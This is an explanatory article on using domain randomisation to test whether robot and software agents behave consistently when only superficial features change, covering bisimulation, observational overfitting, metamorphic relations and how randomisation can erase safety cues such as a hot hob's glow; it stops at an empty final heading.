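# Domain randomisation as a robustness test for AI agents' behaviour

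## What domain randomisation is and how a training method became a test

Domain randomisation is a technique in which a simulator randomly varies some features of an environment before each run, within a range the designer has chosen. These features might include the colour of a table, the position of a lamp, the angle of a camera or the visual theme of an app. Roboticists adopted the technique in the 2010s so that what robots learned in simulation, where practice is inexpensive and mistakes damage nothing, would still work on real hardware. Researchers now also use it to test whether trained agents behave the same way when only superficial features of their environment change.

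### Agents, states and observations

An agent is a system that repeatedly receives information about an environment and acts in it to complete a task. Its policy is the rule that turns this information into actions, usually a neural network in current systems. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an end. The simulator is the program that computes the environment. It tracks where everything is, applies each action, calculates what happens next and produces the agent's next input.

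Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach for a ball on a table. The simulator put the ball in a new place in each episode. The policy received a colour image, 64 pixels square, and in some versions readings from the arm's joints. It then moved the gripper up to 5 cm along each axis. A training episode ended when the gripper came within 10 cm of the ball's centre, or after 100 steps.

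Inside the simulator, the ball and the arm have exact coordinates. This true condition of the simulated world is called the latent state, and the policy can't access it directly. The policy instead receives an image, which the observation function produces from the latent state. The image can omit parts of the latent state. For example, when the gripper blocks the camera's view of the ball, the ball's position is still in the latent state, but the ball doesn't appear in the image.

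A software agent might be asked to cancel Tuesday's appointment in a calendar app. The latent state is the app's stored list of appointments and which window is open. The observation function is the code that draws the screen, and the agent receives a screenshot. Its actions are clicks and keystrokes. Switching the app from a light theme to a dark one changes nearly every pixel of the screenshot but doesn't change the appointments.

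*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) expresses this split by writing an observation as o(x, e), where x stands for the properties that matter to the decision and e for those that do not, and the two vary independently. In the paper's example, x is an object's pose, e is its texture, and a rendering engine combines them into an image. The features in e are nuisance factors. One draw of their values produces one variant of the environment, and an agent is invariant to a factor if its behaviour stays the same when that factor changes. Using this notation requires first sorting the features into x and e, which is often the hard part.

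### Origins in robot training

A network that learns from simulated images tends to do badly on a real robot, because rendered scenes do not look like photographs. Roboticists call this mismatch, together with the errors in simulated physics, the reality gap. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tried to close this gap by making the simulation more varied instead of more realistic. Robot policies have changed a great deal in the nine years since, but the method still relies on the same reasoning.

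They trained a network to take a single camera image of a table and output the coordinates of an object on it, such as a cone or a cube. For every training image, the simulator drew new textures for the table, the floor, the background, the robot and all the objects. Each texture was a flat random colour, a gradient between two random colours or a checker pattern, and none was meant to look realistic. The simulator also varied the number, position and shine of the lights and placed up to ten distractor objects on the table. It shifted the camera within a 10 by 5 by 10 cm box and slightly changed its angle and field of view.

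Training on randomised images can help a robot in a real room because the network learns to ignore the features that were randomised. If the cube is pink in one training image and a green checkerboard in the next, its colour doesn't indicate where it is. The network can reduce its error only by relying on features that do, mainly shape and size. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* makes the same point formally. When the correct label does not depend on a randomised factor, minimising the average error over random draws of that factor pushes the network towards predictions that ignore it. A photograph of a real cube then differs from the training images mostly in ways the network has learned to disregard. Tobin and colleagues hoped that the real world would look to the model like "just another variation". This is not guaranteed, because a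 real scene can always differ in some respect that nobody thought to vary.

In their experiments it mostly held. The detectors' average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 webcam photographs covering eight kinds of object, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images, so part of the gap remained. Using positions from two of the most accurate detectors, a real robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts on cluttered tables. Accuracy depended a good deal on how varied the training images were. With 10,000 training images, it dropped sharply when there were fewer than 1,000 distinct textures. When real distractors were on the table, detectors trained without distractors had an average error of 7.2 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for the full method. Only the detector was learned, and off-the-shelf planning software moved the arm, so the experiment showed that perception transferred, not that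 a whole learned policy would.

### Visual and dynamics randomisation

Tobin and colleagues varied some features that affect the right answer, such as the cube's position, and others that don't, such as its texture. Every feature that a simulator can vary falls into one of these two groups, and changes to the physics usually affect the right answer.

*Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (Slaoui, Clements and colleagues, 2019) explicitly distinguishes visual randomisation, where differences between variants should not affect the policy, from dynamics randomisation, which varies things like mass and friction and where the agent should learn to adjust. A full bottle needs a firmer grip than an empty one, and a walking robot that steps the same way on ice as on carpet will fall over. In *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025),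 a recent example of dynamics randomisation, the simulator varies the physical properties of the robot, its joints and its surroundings, and gives the robot a random shove every five seconds. One of the two policy networks receives the randomised masses as an input, which makes sense only if mass should influence the action.

The distinction can be stated formally. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, describes a task as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Slaoui and colleagues define visual randomisation as a set of functions, each written φ, that change how the states appear to the agent but nothing else in this description. Repainting the table doesn't change the effect of a push or the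 reward it earns. Changing the friction alters the transition rule, so the best action may change too.

They also show how the policy's sensitivity to appearance feeds through to its results. Let K be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities, per unit of change in appearance, across all states and all pairs of variants. If no single reward is larger than R, the expected total rewards η₁ and η₂ in two variants satisfy

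|η₁ − η₂| ≤ 2RK‖φ₁ − φ₂‖ / (1 − γ)²

where ‖φ₁ − φ₂‖ is the largest difference in appearance between them. A policy that barely responds to a repainted wall therefore cannot do much worse in front of one. As a guarantee the bound is loose: with γ at 0.99, a common choice, dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies the rest by 10,000. It also runs in one direction only. Two variants can yield the same total reward while the agent does quite different things in them, which is a reason to look at behaviour and not just at scores.

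Robotics practice often mixes the two kinds. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) randomises five factors once per episode and sorts them into appearance factors (background, lighting, clutter on the table) and spatial factors (table height, camera position). Moving the camera changes only the picture, but raising the table also changes where the arm has to go, so an agent that moved exactly as before would make a mistake. A set of factors randomised for training therefore can't simply be reused to check that behaviour stays constant.

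*AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the method to agents that act by calling software tools, and groups its disturbances by the part of the task they affect. Typing errors in a user's request affect the observation, useless extra tools affect the set of available actions, misleading tool descriptions affect the reward, and temporary errors while a tool is running affect the transitions. The typing errors are most like a repainted table, since the user still wants the same thing. A temporary error is more like a change in friction, because the agent should respond to it, perhaps by trying the call again. A test of invariance suits only visual and other observational factors, because they are the only ones that should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

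### From training to testing

A policy trained on random visuals may still respond to them. Slaoui and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart in front of randomly coloured backgrounds, and found that its scores afterwards still varied widely from one colour to another. Invariance to such changes therefore has to be measured after training.

Tobin and colleagues used the variants in training and tested on a fixed collection of photographs. A randomised test instead uses variants to measure an agent that does no further learning. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *HandsOn*, a benchmark for robot hands, state that randomisation in training and in testing "serve different roles". They add that fresh draws from the training range show how well the agent does under familiar conditions, whereas measuring robustness to a shift requires combinations held back from training,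 or a wider range.

Researchers have used domain randomisation for testing almost as long as they have used it for training. Dai and colleagues ran their trained agents under nine visual conditions, including dim light, a reflective surface and a camera moved 20 cm to one side. In *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025) proposed that robot benchmarks should vary object placement, number of objects, textures, lighting and camera position as standard. *X2Real* (2026) includes randomisation in all its evaluation tasks.

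Some studies randomise conditions in both training and testing, which makes their tables easy to misread. *VLK* (2026) trained four walking policies for a humanoid robot, with visual randomisation ranging from none to full, and then tested them all under random lighting and camera conditions. The policy trained without randomisation succeeded 41% of the time. The policy trained with full randomisation succeeded 90% of the time, but it had trained on the same kinds of change that it faced in the test.

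With the agent fixed, the test is a comparison between a reference setting and a distribution of settings. Let s₀ be the starting latent state, e₀ the reference setting of the nuisance factors, and e a setting that the simulator draws from a chosen distribution P. Let B(s₀, e) be a record of what the agent did in the episode: whether it finished the task, what it touched, which steps it took. The tester compares B(s₀, e₀) with B(s₀, e) over many starting states and many draws of e. If B is a single number, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, the simplest summary is the difference between two averages:

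gap = E[B(s₀, e₀)] − E[B(s₀, e)]

The first average is taken over starting states, and the second over both starting states and draws from P. Any result depends on P, so a gap of zero across twenty shades of grey wall is no evidence about how the agent would behave with a red wall.

For the comparison to be clean, the two sides must differ only in e. *LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a set of household tasks for humanoid robots, pairs each randomised episode with an unrandomised one that uses the same random seed and the same procedure for setting up the start. Where the randomisation adds distractor objects, the simulator first returns the robot and the task objects to the positions they would have had without the distractors. *FailPatch* (2026), which presents a method for correcting the failures of robot policies, controls the comparison less strictly. Object position, size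 and identity vary in both its clean and its randomised tests, and only the randomised tests also change the visuals and the scene.

The reference setting need not be the easier one. In the study by Dai and colleagues, one group of arms trained on randomised visuals without joint readings performed almost perfectly under randomised visuals but reached only 65% of targets under the simulator's plain default visuals. Their gap is negative by the definition above, and a negative gap is as much a failure of invariance as a positive one.

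### The agents that current tests examine

In robotics, many current tests examine vision-language-action models, which are networks that take camera images and a written instruction ("put the cup on the plate") and output robot movements. Ten of the twelve policies that Wang and colleagues evaluate are of this type. Their networks output short sequences of commands, and a separate controller turns these into motion while keeping the robot on its feet. The test therefore measures the policy and the controller together, and Wang and colleagues use the same controller for all twelve policies to keep the comparison fair.

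The software counterpart is the UI agent, which operates programs through the screen by clicking, typing and scrolling, like the calendar agent above. A tester can randomise the theme, the font, the window size and the placement of buttons. Moving a button changes where the agent has to click without changing which button is the right choice, a complication that mostly doesn't arise with robots, since the right arm movement stays the same when a tester moves the camera. For a UI agent, B therefore has to record which button the agent pressed, not where it clicked. Otherwise, a perfectly consistent agent will appear to change its behaviour every time the layout changes.

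## Deciding which changes should leave behaviour unchanged

Before running a randomised test, someone has to decide which features of the environment are nuisance factors, and this depends on the task. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a robot that washes dishes in a kitchen. New wallpaper makes no difference to that job, but the positions of the dishes and the dirt on them do. If the same robot had to strip the walls instead, it would need to respond to the wallpaper and could ignore the dishes.

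Which changes should leave behaviour unchanged depends on what the agent should avoid as well as on its goal. If a delivery robot only has to reach a door quickly, it can treat a rug as a patch of floor in another colour. If muddy wheel marks on the rug count as damage, the robot should use the colour to tell where not to drive, even though its goal is the same. A list of nuisance factors therefore depends on which harms the agent should avoid, including any that the task's reward leaves out.

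### Observational overfitting

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that come to rely on features that should not matter. They start from a single latent process, meaning a fixed set of states, actions, rewards and transition rules. A parameter θ, much like the number of a game level, selects the observation function through which the agent sees this process:

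φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here f picks out the useful features of the state s and is the same for every θ. The function g_θ produces decorative features, such as background art, that vary with θ. The function h combines the two into the agent's observation. The agent trains on a finite sample of θs, and the generalisation gap is its average reward on that sample minus its average reward over the whole distribution. Since the latent process never changes, the gap can only come from the observations. Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting.

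The decorative part g_θ(s) depends on the state, so it can carry information about it. In a side-scrolling game, the clouds move backwards as the character moves forwards, so their position indicates progress within one level but not in a level with different clouds. This differs from the o(x, e) notation, in which the nuisance factors vary independently of everything that matters.

In a linear version of the set-up, the state is a list of numbers, and the observation stacks two transformations of it, one fixed and one specific to the level. With a single training level, a policy can read the state from the fixed part, the level-specific part or a mixture of the two, and earn the same reward. Only a policy that ignores the level-specific part will still work on a new level. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard training procedure,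 can't remove the dependence on the level-specific part. In their simulations of the longer problem, the gap between performance on training levels and new levels grew roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions in the level-specific part.

Song and colleagues also found the effect in the commercial game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. They trained an agent on 47 levels, rewarding it for moving forward, until it scored 5,000, and then tested it on 11 levels it had never seen. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the network highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner of the screen. They then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it also reached 5,000. It couldn't see any enemies or obstacles, so it must have learned what to do at each timer reading. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, average reward on the unseen levels rose from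 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. A gain of about a tenth is modest, but the clouds and textures were still on the screen, and the unseen levels had new layouts as well as new decoration.

*Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) separates two causes of this kind of overfitting. An agent may take in too much information, like a self-driving car that registers the make of every other car as well as its position, and may then struggle when it meets an unfamiliar make. An agent may also take in too little, like a robot that memorises background landmarks as cues for its turns and never learns to recognise the obstacles. Both would fail a test that changed irrelevant visual details, but only the robot lacks information it needs.

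Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, disagree with one part of the original framework. Song and colleagues treat each θ as a separate decision problem, but Bertoin and Rachelson argue that there is only one problem, which the agent sees in different ways. Their reading suits a test of invariance better because, if the problem is the same in every variant, an action that is right in a given latent state under one appearance is right under all of them.

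### Randomisation as an intervention

*Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses ideas from causal inference to tell whether a particular change keeps the problem the same. In causal inference, an intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system while the rest works as before. The paper treats visual domain randomisation as an intervention on the observation function. A rendering intervention changes how the simulator draws the scene, for instance by moving the camera or altering a texture. A post-rendering intervention edits the finished picture, for instance by cropping, rotating or flipping it.

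Their criterion for a harmless intervention is bisimulation, a relation that groups together states that are equivalent for the purposes of the task. Let R(s, a) be the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and let T(G | s, a) be the probability that this action leads to some state in the group G. Two states s₁ and s₂ can belong to the same group only if, for every action a,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

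T(G | s₁, a) = T(G | s₂, a) for every group G

The reward condition means that each action gives the same immediate reward in both states. The transition condition means that each action has the same probability from both states of leading to any given group of equivalent states. Together they imply that any sequence of actions produces rewards with the same probabilities from either state. Two kitchens with the same dirty plates in the same places but different wallpaper meet both conditions. The definition depends on R, so adding a penalty can split a group in two, as with the muddy rug.

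The transition condition identifies relevant features that don't affect the immediate reward. In Zhang and colleagues' pole-balancing example, the immediate reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but future reward also depends on how fast the cart and the pole are moving, so the two speeds aren't nuisance factors. In general, a factor is relevant if it influences the reward at any later step, however indirectly.

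If exact equality is required, a tiny difference in friction is enough to make two states count as different. Mozifian and colleagues therefore also use a graded distance, which adds the difference in the two states' immediate rewards to the difference between their likely next states. States with a distance of zero are bisimilar.

The definition extends from pairs of states to whole environments, which are bisimilar if they have the same structure once equivalent states are merged. Mozifian and colleagues call an intervention valid if it improves generalisation, and they prove that every intervention that yields an environment bisimilar to the original is valid. Their proof uses earlier work on causal inference, which showed that an intervention is valid unless it acts on the target variable. In reinforcement learning, the target is the reward and whatever determines future reward. Zhang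 and colleagues had shown that the features that influence reward, directly or through later states, are enough to define a bisimulation. An intervention that preserves bisimilarity therefore does not act on the target, so it is valid.

Taken literally, the theorem is too strong, because changing nothing also yields a bisimilar environment and improves nothing. Mozifian and colleagues warn in their introduction that varying irrelevant factors can make a robot do worse in the real world. Testing needs only a weaker conclusion. If two variants are bisimilar, the same actions have the same prospects in both, so the agent has no reason to act differently between them.

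They also warn against changing colours that the task depends on. If an agent has to reach a red goal and an image edit changes the goal's colour, the image no longer matches the reward function. In their own training environments, they varied the background and the table but kept the appearance of the arm and the target constant.

### Keeping different situations distinguishable

The warning about the red goal is sound, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. A change to rendering never alters the latent process, so the recoloured environment is bisimilar to the original. An environment rendered entirely in black would be bisimilar too. Bisimilarity guarantees that the right action is unchanged, even though the agent may no longer be able to work out which action that is.

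Suppose a red target ball and a blue decoy lie on the table, and the simulator swaps their colours in half of the variants. When a picture shows red on the left and blue on the right, the target is on the left in an ordinary variant and on the right in a swapped one. An agent that sees only this picture can't tell which variant it is in, so it can only guess. Flipping the image causes the same problem on a symmetrical table, because a flipped picture of a ball on the left is identical to an ordinary picture of a ball on the right.

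The theorem builds on work by Zhang and colleagues, who rule out such cases by assuming that each observation comes from only one latent state, even across environments. If state s in one environment and state s′ in another can produce the same observation, then s and s′ must be the same state. Where this assumption fails, an agent's estimates of future reward must contain some error, and Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on it. The bound is the probability of mistaking one state for another multiplied by the smallest nonzero difference in future reward between states.

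An observation can include more than one image. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) makes the same assumption, and in its example the observation is a stack of camera images and the latent state is the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. A single image would show where the joints are but not how fast they are moving. For an agent with memory, the relevant observation is everything it has seen so far in the episode.

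A weaker assumption than this is enough for a test of invariance. For every observation the agent might receive in any variant, at least one action must be acceptable in all the latent states that could have produced it. Two states can therefore look identical if the same action is right in both, as with two kitchens that differ only in what is inside a closed cupboard. Song and colleagues took a similar precaution in their linear experiments, choosing transformations so that the observation kept all the information needed for the best action.

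The difference between two observations also has to be large enough to notice. It would be unreasonable to fail a robot for missing a one-shade difference in a single pixel, even though the two images are mathematically distinct.

A factor is therefore a nuisance factor over a given range if the variants stay bisimilar and situations that call for different actions still look different. The range matters as well as the factor. For example, dimming a lamp is harmless only until the target becomes too dark to see.

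### What "unchanged" can mean

After choosing which factors to vary, the tester has to choose which aspect of behaviour should stay the same. This could be the success rate, the sequence of actions or compliance with a constraint.

The weakest claim is that the agent's success rate is the same in the reference setting and the variants. Equal success rates can hide changes in individual outcomes. If an agent succeeds from one half of the starting states when the table is white and from the other half when it is brown, its success rate is 50% both times, even though changing the table's colour reverses every outcome.

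Requiring the same sequence of actions is much stricter. If the simulator's physics is deterministic, identical actions from the same starting state lead to identical results, so success and compliance can't change either. This is often too strict, because an agent that goes left round an obstacle one time and right the next has done nothing wrong if both ways are equally good. Many policies also choose their actions partly at random, so their actions will differ between two runs of the same variant.

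A claim about compliance covers only whether the agent ever did something forbidden. An agent may take a new route, or drop what it is carrying, and still comply. Claiming "no violation in any variant" is safer than claiming consistent behaviour, because an agent that breaks the rule equally often in every variant is also consistent. A robot that never moves will usually comply, so a compliance claim needs an accompanying claim about task success.

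### Writing the claims as metamorphic relations

Metamorphic relations are an established way for software testers to state how a program's output for an altered input should relate to its output for the original. People can often state such a relation even though, for many programs, nobody can say what the correct output is for each input. If a program marks lesions in a medical scan, for example, attaching a separate piece of image to the scan should not make any marks disappear. A tester can check this without knowing where the lesions are.

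In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to neural networks that steer a car from camera images. It is impractical to specify the correct steering angle for every photograph of a road, but the car should behave similarly when only the light changes. They altered photographs in nine ways, including brightness, contrast, blur, fog and rain, and found thousands of errors in three of the best networks from a public self-driving competition.

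*DeepRoad* (2018) gives the relation as a formula. Let D(i) be the steering angle that the network chooses for image i, let τ(i) be the same image with different weather, and let ε be a tolerance. The network is inconsistent on image i if

|D(i) − D(τ(i))| > ε

and the score is the number of images for which this holds. The tolerance is there because a slight change in steering can still be safe.

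Other driving tests require the car's behaviour to change with the weather. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses one relation in which the car should slow down when the weather changes from sunny to rainy, and another in which it should slow down at night. Rain can thus be a nuisance factor for the steering angle but a relevant factor for the speed. A test that required the car to drive identically in the rain would fail a car for slowing down to stay safe.

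Steering angles for separate images are also a poor measure of an agent's behaviour over a whole episode. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) compare complete paths of a robot's gripper. They tested five vision-language-action models on two simulated robots, starting from 1,864 successful episodes and altering each in five ways. Three of the alterations should leave the path unchanged: replacing a verb in the instruction with a synonym ("grab the apple" for "pick the apple"), adding an object that is not in the way, and changing the brightness of the light. The other two should change the path. They measured the difference between paths with the Fréchet distance, which is roughly the largest separation between two points travelling along the two paths from start to finish, when their speeds are chosen to keep that separation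 as small as possible.

With a tolerance of 20 cm, 6,286 of the 9,320 altered episodes were flagged. In 1,991 of them the robot completed the task but broke the relation, in 1,776 it failed the task but satisfied the relation, and in 2,519 it failed the task and broke the relation. These totals combine all five alterations, so they are not a count of invariance failures. They do show that a robot can complete the task on a different path or fail it on a similar one. For example, a gripper that closes 2 cm to one side of an apple has followed almost the same path as before but is holding nothing, so once the relation allows a tolerance, satisfying it no longer guarantees success.

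How often a model breaks the relations depends heavily on the tolerance. Valle and colleagues set theirs at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances they measured in a preliminary analysis. The robots broke the relations in 77% of episodes at 10 cm, 48% at 20 cm and 25% at 30 cm, close to the rates of roughly 80%, 50% and 20% expected from the percentiles alone.

The results also depend on which changes are expected to leave behaviour unchanged. Adding an object caused the most violations in most of the comparisons. Valle and colleagues describe this object as "non-interfering", but they placed it 10 cm from the target. Some of the violations may therefore have been the gripper reasonably swinging wide to avoid the object.

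### A robot beside a hot hob

An invented example combines these decisions. A simulated robot arm moves cups from a kitchen worktop to a tray on the far side of a single-ring hob. The robot may briefly rest a cup on the hob's flat glass top to change its grip, provided the ring is cold, but it must never put a cup on a hot ring. The ring glows red when hot and is dark grey when cold. The robot has a camera but no heat sensor, so the glow is its only evidence of the temperature. The rule about the hot ring is part of the task whether or not the reward function includes it.

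The latent state contains the positions of the arm and the cups, the weight of each cup and the temperature of the ring. The tester might sort the factors like this:

| Factor | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and pattern of the worktop | Nuisance | The cups, tray and ring are where they were |
| Colour of the walls | Nuisance | Nothing in the task involves the walls |
| Colour of the cups | Nuisance | The robot has to clear every cup |
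| Brightness of the room, within limits | Nuisance | The cups and the glow remain visible |
| Small shifts of the camera | Nuisance | The picture changes but the right movement doesn't |
| Position of the cups | Relevant | The arm has to reach somewhere else |
| Height of the worktop | Relevant | The arm has to stop higher or lower |
| Weight of the cups | Relevant | A full cup needs a firmer grip and steadier handling |
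| Temperature of the ring | Relevant | The robot may rest a cup on the ring only when it is cold |

Some changes are acceptable on their own but not in combination. White cups are fine and so is a white worktop, but white cups on a white worktop may be invisible in flat light. The tester therefore has to check that objects can be told apart in each complete variant, rather than checking each factor separately.

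The list of nuisance factors leaves out the colour of the ring, although a simulator handles it like any other surface colour. Randomising it would not change the temperature, the cups or the rewards, so the variants would be bisimilar. But red would no longer indicate a hot ring and grey a cold one, so the robot would have no way of knowing where it could safely put a cup.

To write a metamorphic relation for the worktop, the tester takes an episode with an oak worktop and reruns it from the same latent state with a white one. The tester can reasonably expect a similar success rate over many such pairs, a similar path within some tolerance, and no cup on a hot ring in either run. If the simulator instead adds a fruit bowl near the cups, the tester should drop the claim about the path, since the arm may need to go round the bowl. The claim about the hot ring should still hold when relevant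 factors change, such as the weight of the cup or the height of the worktop, even though these should change how the arm moves.

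## Finding the safety-relevant features that randomisation would remove

In the hob example, the tester kept the ring's colour off the list of nuisance factors, but a script that recolours every surface would still change it. The tester therefore has to find the safety-relevant features before deciding what to randomise. These features should affect the agent's behaviour because they signal possible harm or a limit on what the agent may do.

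### How the reward decides what counts as relevant

Researchers usually judge relevance by the task's reward. Suppose the robot's only reward is 1 for every cup that reaches the tray, and two states differ only in the temperature of the ring. If heat doesn't make the cups any harder to move, the two states are bisimilar, so the robot never needs to tell them apart. By this standard, giving the ring random colours is harmless.

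Now suppose the robot also loses 10 whenever it puts a cup on a hot ring. The same action then loses 10 in one state and nothing in the other, so the states are no longer bisimilar and the robot needs to tell them apart. Random colours prevent it from doing so, which makes the randomisation invalid even though its code is unchanged.

Judging relevance by reward therefore can't reveal a harm that the reward leaves out. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, review methods that edit an agent's training images. They call an edit "optimality-invariant" if it changes neither the policy nor the future reward the agent can expect from each action, so their criterion depends on the reward too. To illustrate their notation, they list three features that are irrelevant to a self-driving car's task: the style of the buildings,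 the colour of the car and the number of people walking at the roadside. If the reward covers only staying in lane and making progress, the people are irrelevant to it, but a careful driver would still slow down beside a crowd because someone might step into the road.

Mozifian and colleagues note that the choice of what to vary often falls to human designers, who may apply a looser version of the same standard. Wang and colleagues, for instance, describe the randomisation in their household tests as changing the visual context while keeping the task definitions. This requirement is sensible, but it protects only what the definitions include. If a task is defined as "move the cups to the tray", with no mention of the hob, recolouring the hob's ring still meets the requirement.

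### How much information recolouring destroys

Suppose hot and cold rings are equally common and, to keep the colours simple, that hot rings look red and cold ones look black. The robot has no other evidence of the temperature. The simulator then picks a fraction p of the scenes and gives the ring in each one a colour drawn at random from red, black, blue and green, regardless of its heat. The chance of each colour is:

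| Colour of the ring | Chance if the ring is hot | Chance if the ring is cold |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 − p + p/4 | p/4 |
| Black | p/4 | 1 − p + p/4 |
| Blue | p/4 | p/4 |
| Green | p/4 | p/4 |

The best possible guesser picks, for each colour, the temperature that makes that colour more likely. Since hot and cold are equally common, its chance of being right is half the sum of the larger entries in the four rows:

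½ × [2(1 − p + p/4) + 2(p/4)] = 1 − p/2

If the simulator recolours no scenes, p is 0 and the guess is always right. If it recolours half of them, the guess is right 75% of the time. If it recolours all of them, the guess is right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. The number of colours doesn't matter, because the guess is right half the time in any recoloured scene.

With half the scenes recoloured, the chance that a black ring is hot is (1/8) / (1/8 + 5/8), or one in six. A robot that rests cups only on black rings will therefore put one in six of them on a hot ring. A better network or longer training can't reduce this error rate, because the picture doesn't show which black rings are hot. The robot would need another source of evidence, such as steam, the position of the control knob or a heat sensor.

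### Physical features at risk

Recolouring most obviously damages colour codes and signal lights. In *RoboMP-DINOv2*, Qi and Yang (2026) built a simulated kitchen task in which the robot should take the pot off the stove when a light on the stove is green, and put butter into the pot when the light is red. Recolouring the whole picture could turn the green light red, which would indicate the wrong action. Converting the picture to greyscale would remove the colour that distinguishes the two cases.

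More kinds of change can damage written warnings and signs. *LIBERO-VIFO* (Qian, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how robots respond to visual cues such as arrows, notes and signs, proposes a set of signs for robots. Each sign's shape and colour show its category, such as a prohibition or a hazard warning, and a pictogram shows the action or object. A texture swap could hide the category, and blur could make the pictogram unreadable. Flipping the image would reverse any writing.

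Moving a sign can also make it less useful. Qian and colleagues first drew their cues onto the camera image, then placed text cards, signs and codes in the simulated scene as solid objects. Accuracy on questions about the cues fell by 17.7 percentage points on average. When the robot was instructed to follow the cue, its success rate fell by 29.0 points. The researchers suggest that other objects may have blocked the cue, or that it looked different from some angles. Most of these cues were task instructions rather than warnings of danger, so the result is only indirect evidence about warnings.

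Randomisation can also hide a hazard without changing the hazard itself. A black cable is easy to see on a pale carpet, but a texture swap that turns the carpet black will hide it, and dim light may too. A glass door may be visible only because of a reflection, which disappears when the lamp moves.

Cropping and added clutter can remove or hide people, or parts of them. Ma and colleagues describe cropping as harmless in many robot tasks, since the robot stands in the middle of the picture and only background lies near the edges. But when a person reaches into the robot's workspace, the hand comes in from the edge. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) contains tests in which a robot has to work around simulated human hands holding objects in many different ways. Cropping those pictures, or putting a random box in front of the hand, would remove or hide what the robot has to avoid. Random textures, such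 as a green checker pattern, may make a hand no longer look like a hand.

Signs of heat or damage, such as scorch marks, cracks in glass and frayed insulation on a wire, are often part of a surface, so replacing the surface deletes them. *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow written instructions, randomises materials by choosing from physically plausible finishes, such as ceramic and brushed metal. Choosing only plausible materials can still remove a crack, since an undamaged plate is as plausible as a cracked one. A wet floor differs from a dry one mainly in its shine, so randomising glossiness can make a wet floor look dry.

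A cue that disappears from one camera may remain visible in another. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) tests simulated robots that see the scene through three overlapping cameras and are penalised for unsafe collisions. It applies noise, jitter, glare and occlusion to each view separately, and reports that a method for choosing among the views improved both performance and the ratio of score to penalties. A tester should therefore check everything the robot receives before deciding that glare has hidden a hazard.

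### Warnings on screens

For a UI agent, many safety-relevant features are short pieces of text that a tester could easily mistake for decoration or filler. The cases in this table are invented:

| Feature | Case | Randomisation that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation dialog | The app warns that it will delete 214 files permanently, when the user asked only to archive them | Random pop-ups, which make the warning look like one more box to close |
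| Account name | The agent is about to post from the company's account instead of the user's own | Random account names, or cropping the corner that shows the name |
| Address | A login page has an address one letter different from the bank's | A small window that cuts off the address bar, or a font in which the two letters look alike |
| Permission notice | A folder is marked "Anyone with the link can edit" | A theme that prints the notice in pale grey on white, or a translation that turns "edit" into "view" |

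Some of these randomisations are harmless if the tester applies them consistently. For example, the tester can change the user's name from Rosa to Priya as long as it changes both in the instruction and on the screen. If it changes only on the screen, the agent can't tell which account belongs to the user. Translating a notice accurately keeps its meaning, but the test then also measures whether the agent can read the new language.

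### Tests that can't separate careful agents from careless ones

Randomising a cue can spoil a test even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change. For example, a careful robot might rest cups on a cooker ring only when the ring is black, while a careless one ignores the colour. In ordinary scenes, the careful robot never puts a cup on a hot ring and the careless one does so half the time. If the simulator recolours every ring at random, half of the cups that either robot rests there end up on a hot ring, so the careful robot's caution no longer makes any individual cup safer. It uses the ring less often, but only because fewer rings are black.

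This follows from the arithmetic, but how much it distorts real tests is unknown. Finding out would require putting agents already known to be careful or careless through the same randomised test, and no one appears to have done this.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,632 safety tasks for robots and similar agents, provides part of the method. It scores whether a model identifies a risk separately from whether it handles the risk properly. Separate scores distinguish a robot that missed a hazard from one that noticed it and carried on, which the outcome alone can't do. They could also show that a model stopped recognising a hazard after its appearance changed.

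The tester needs the same scores for the unrandomised scenes. *HomeSafeBench* (2025) tests how well vision-language models (networks that take in images and text and reply in text) inspect simulated homes for dangers. It reports that the models remain far behind people, mainly because they are poor at recognising hazards. An agent that ignores a frayed wire in a randomised kitchen may therefore have ignored it in the original kitchen too.

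### Caution that looks like fragility

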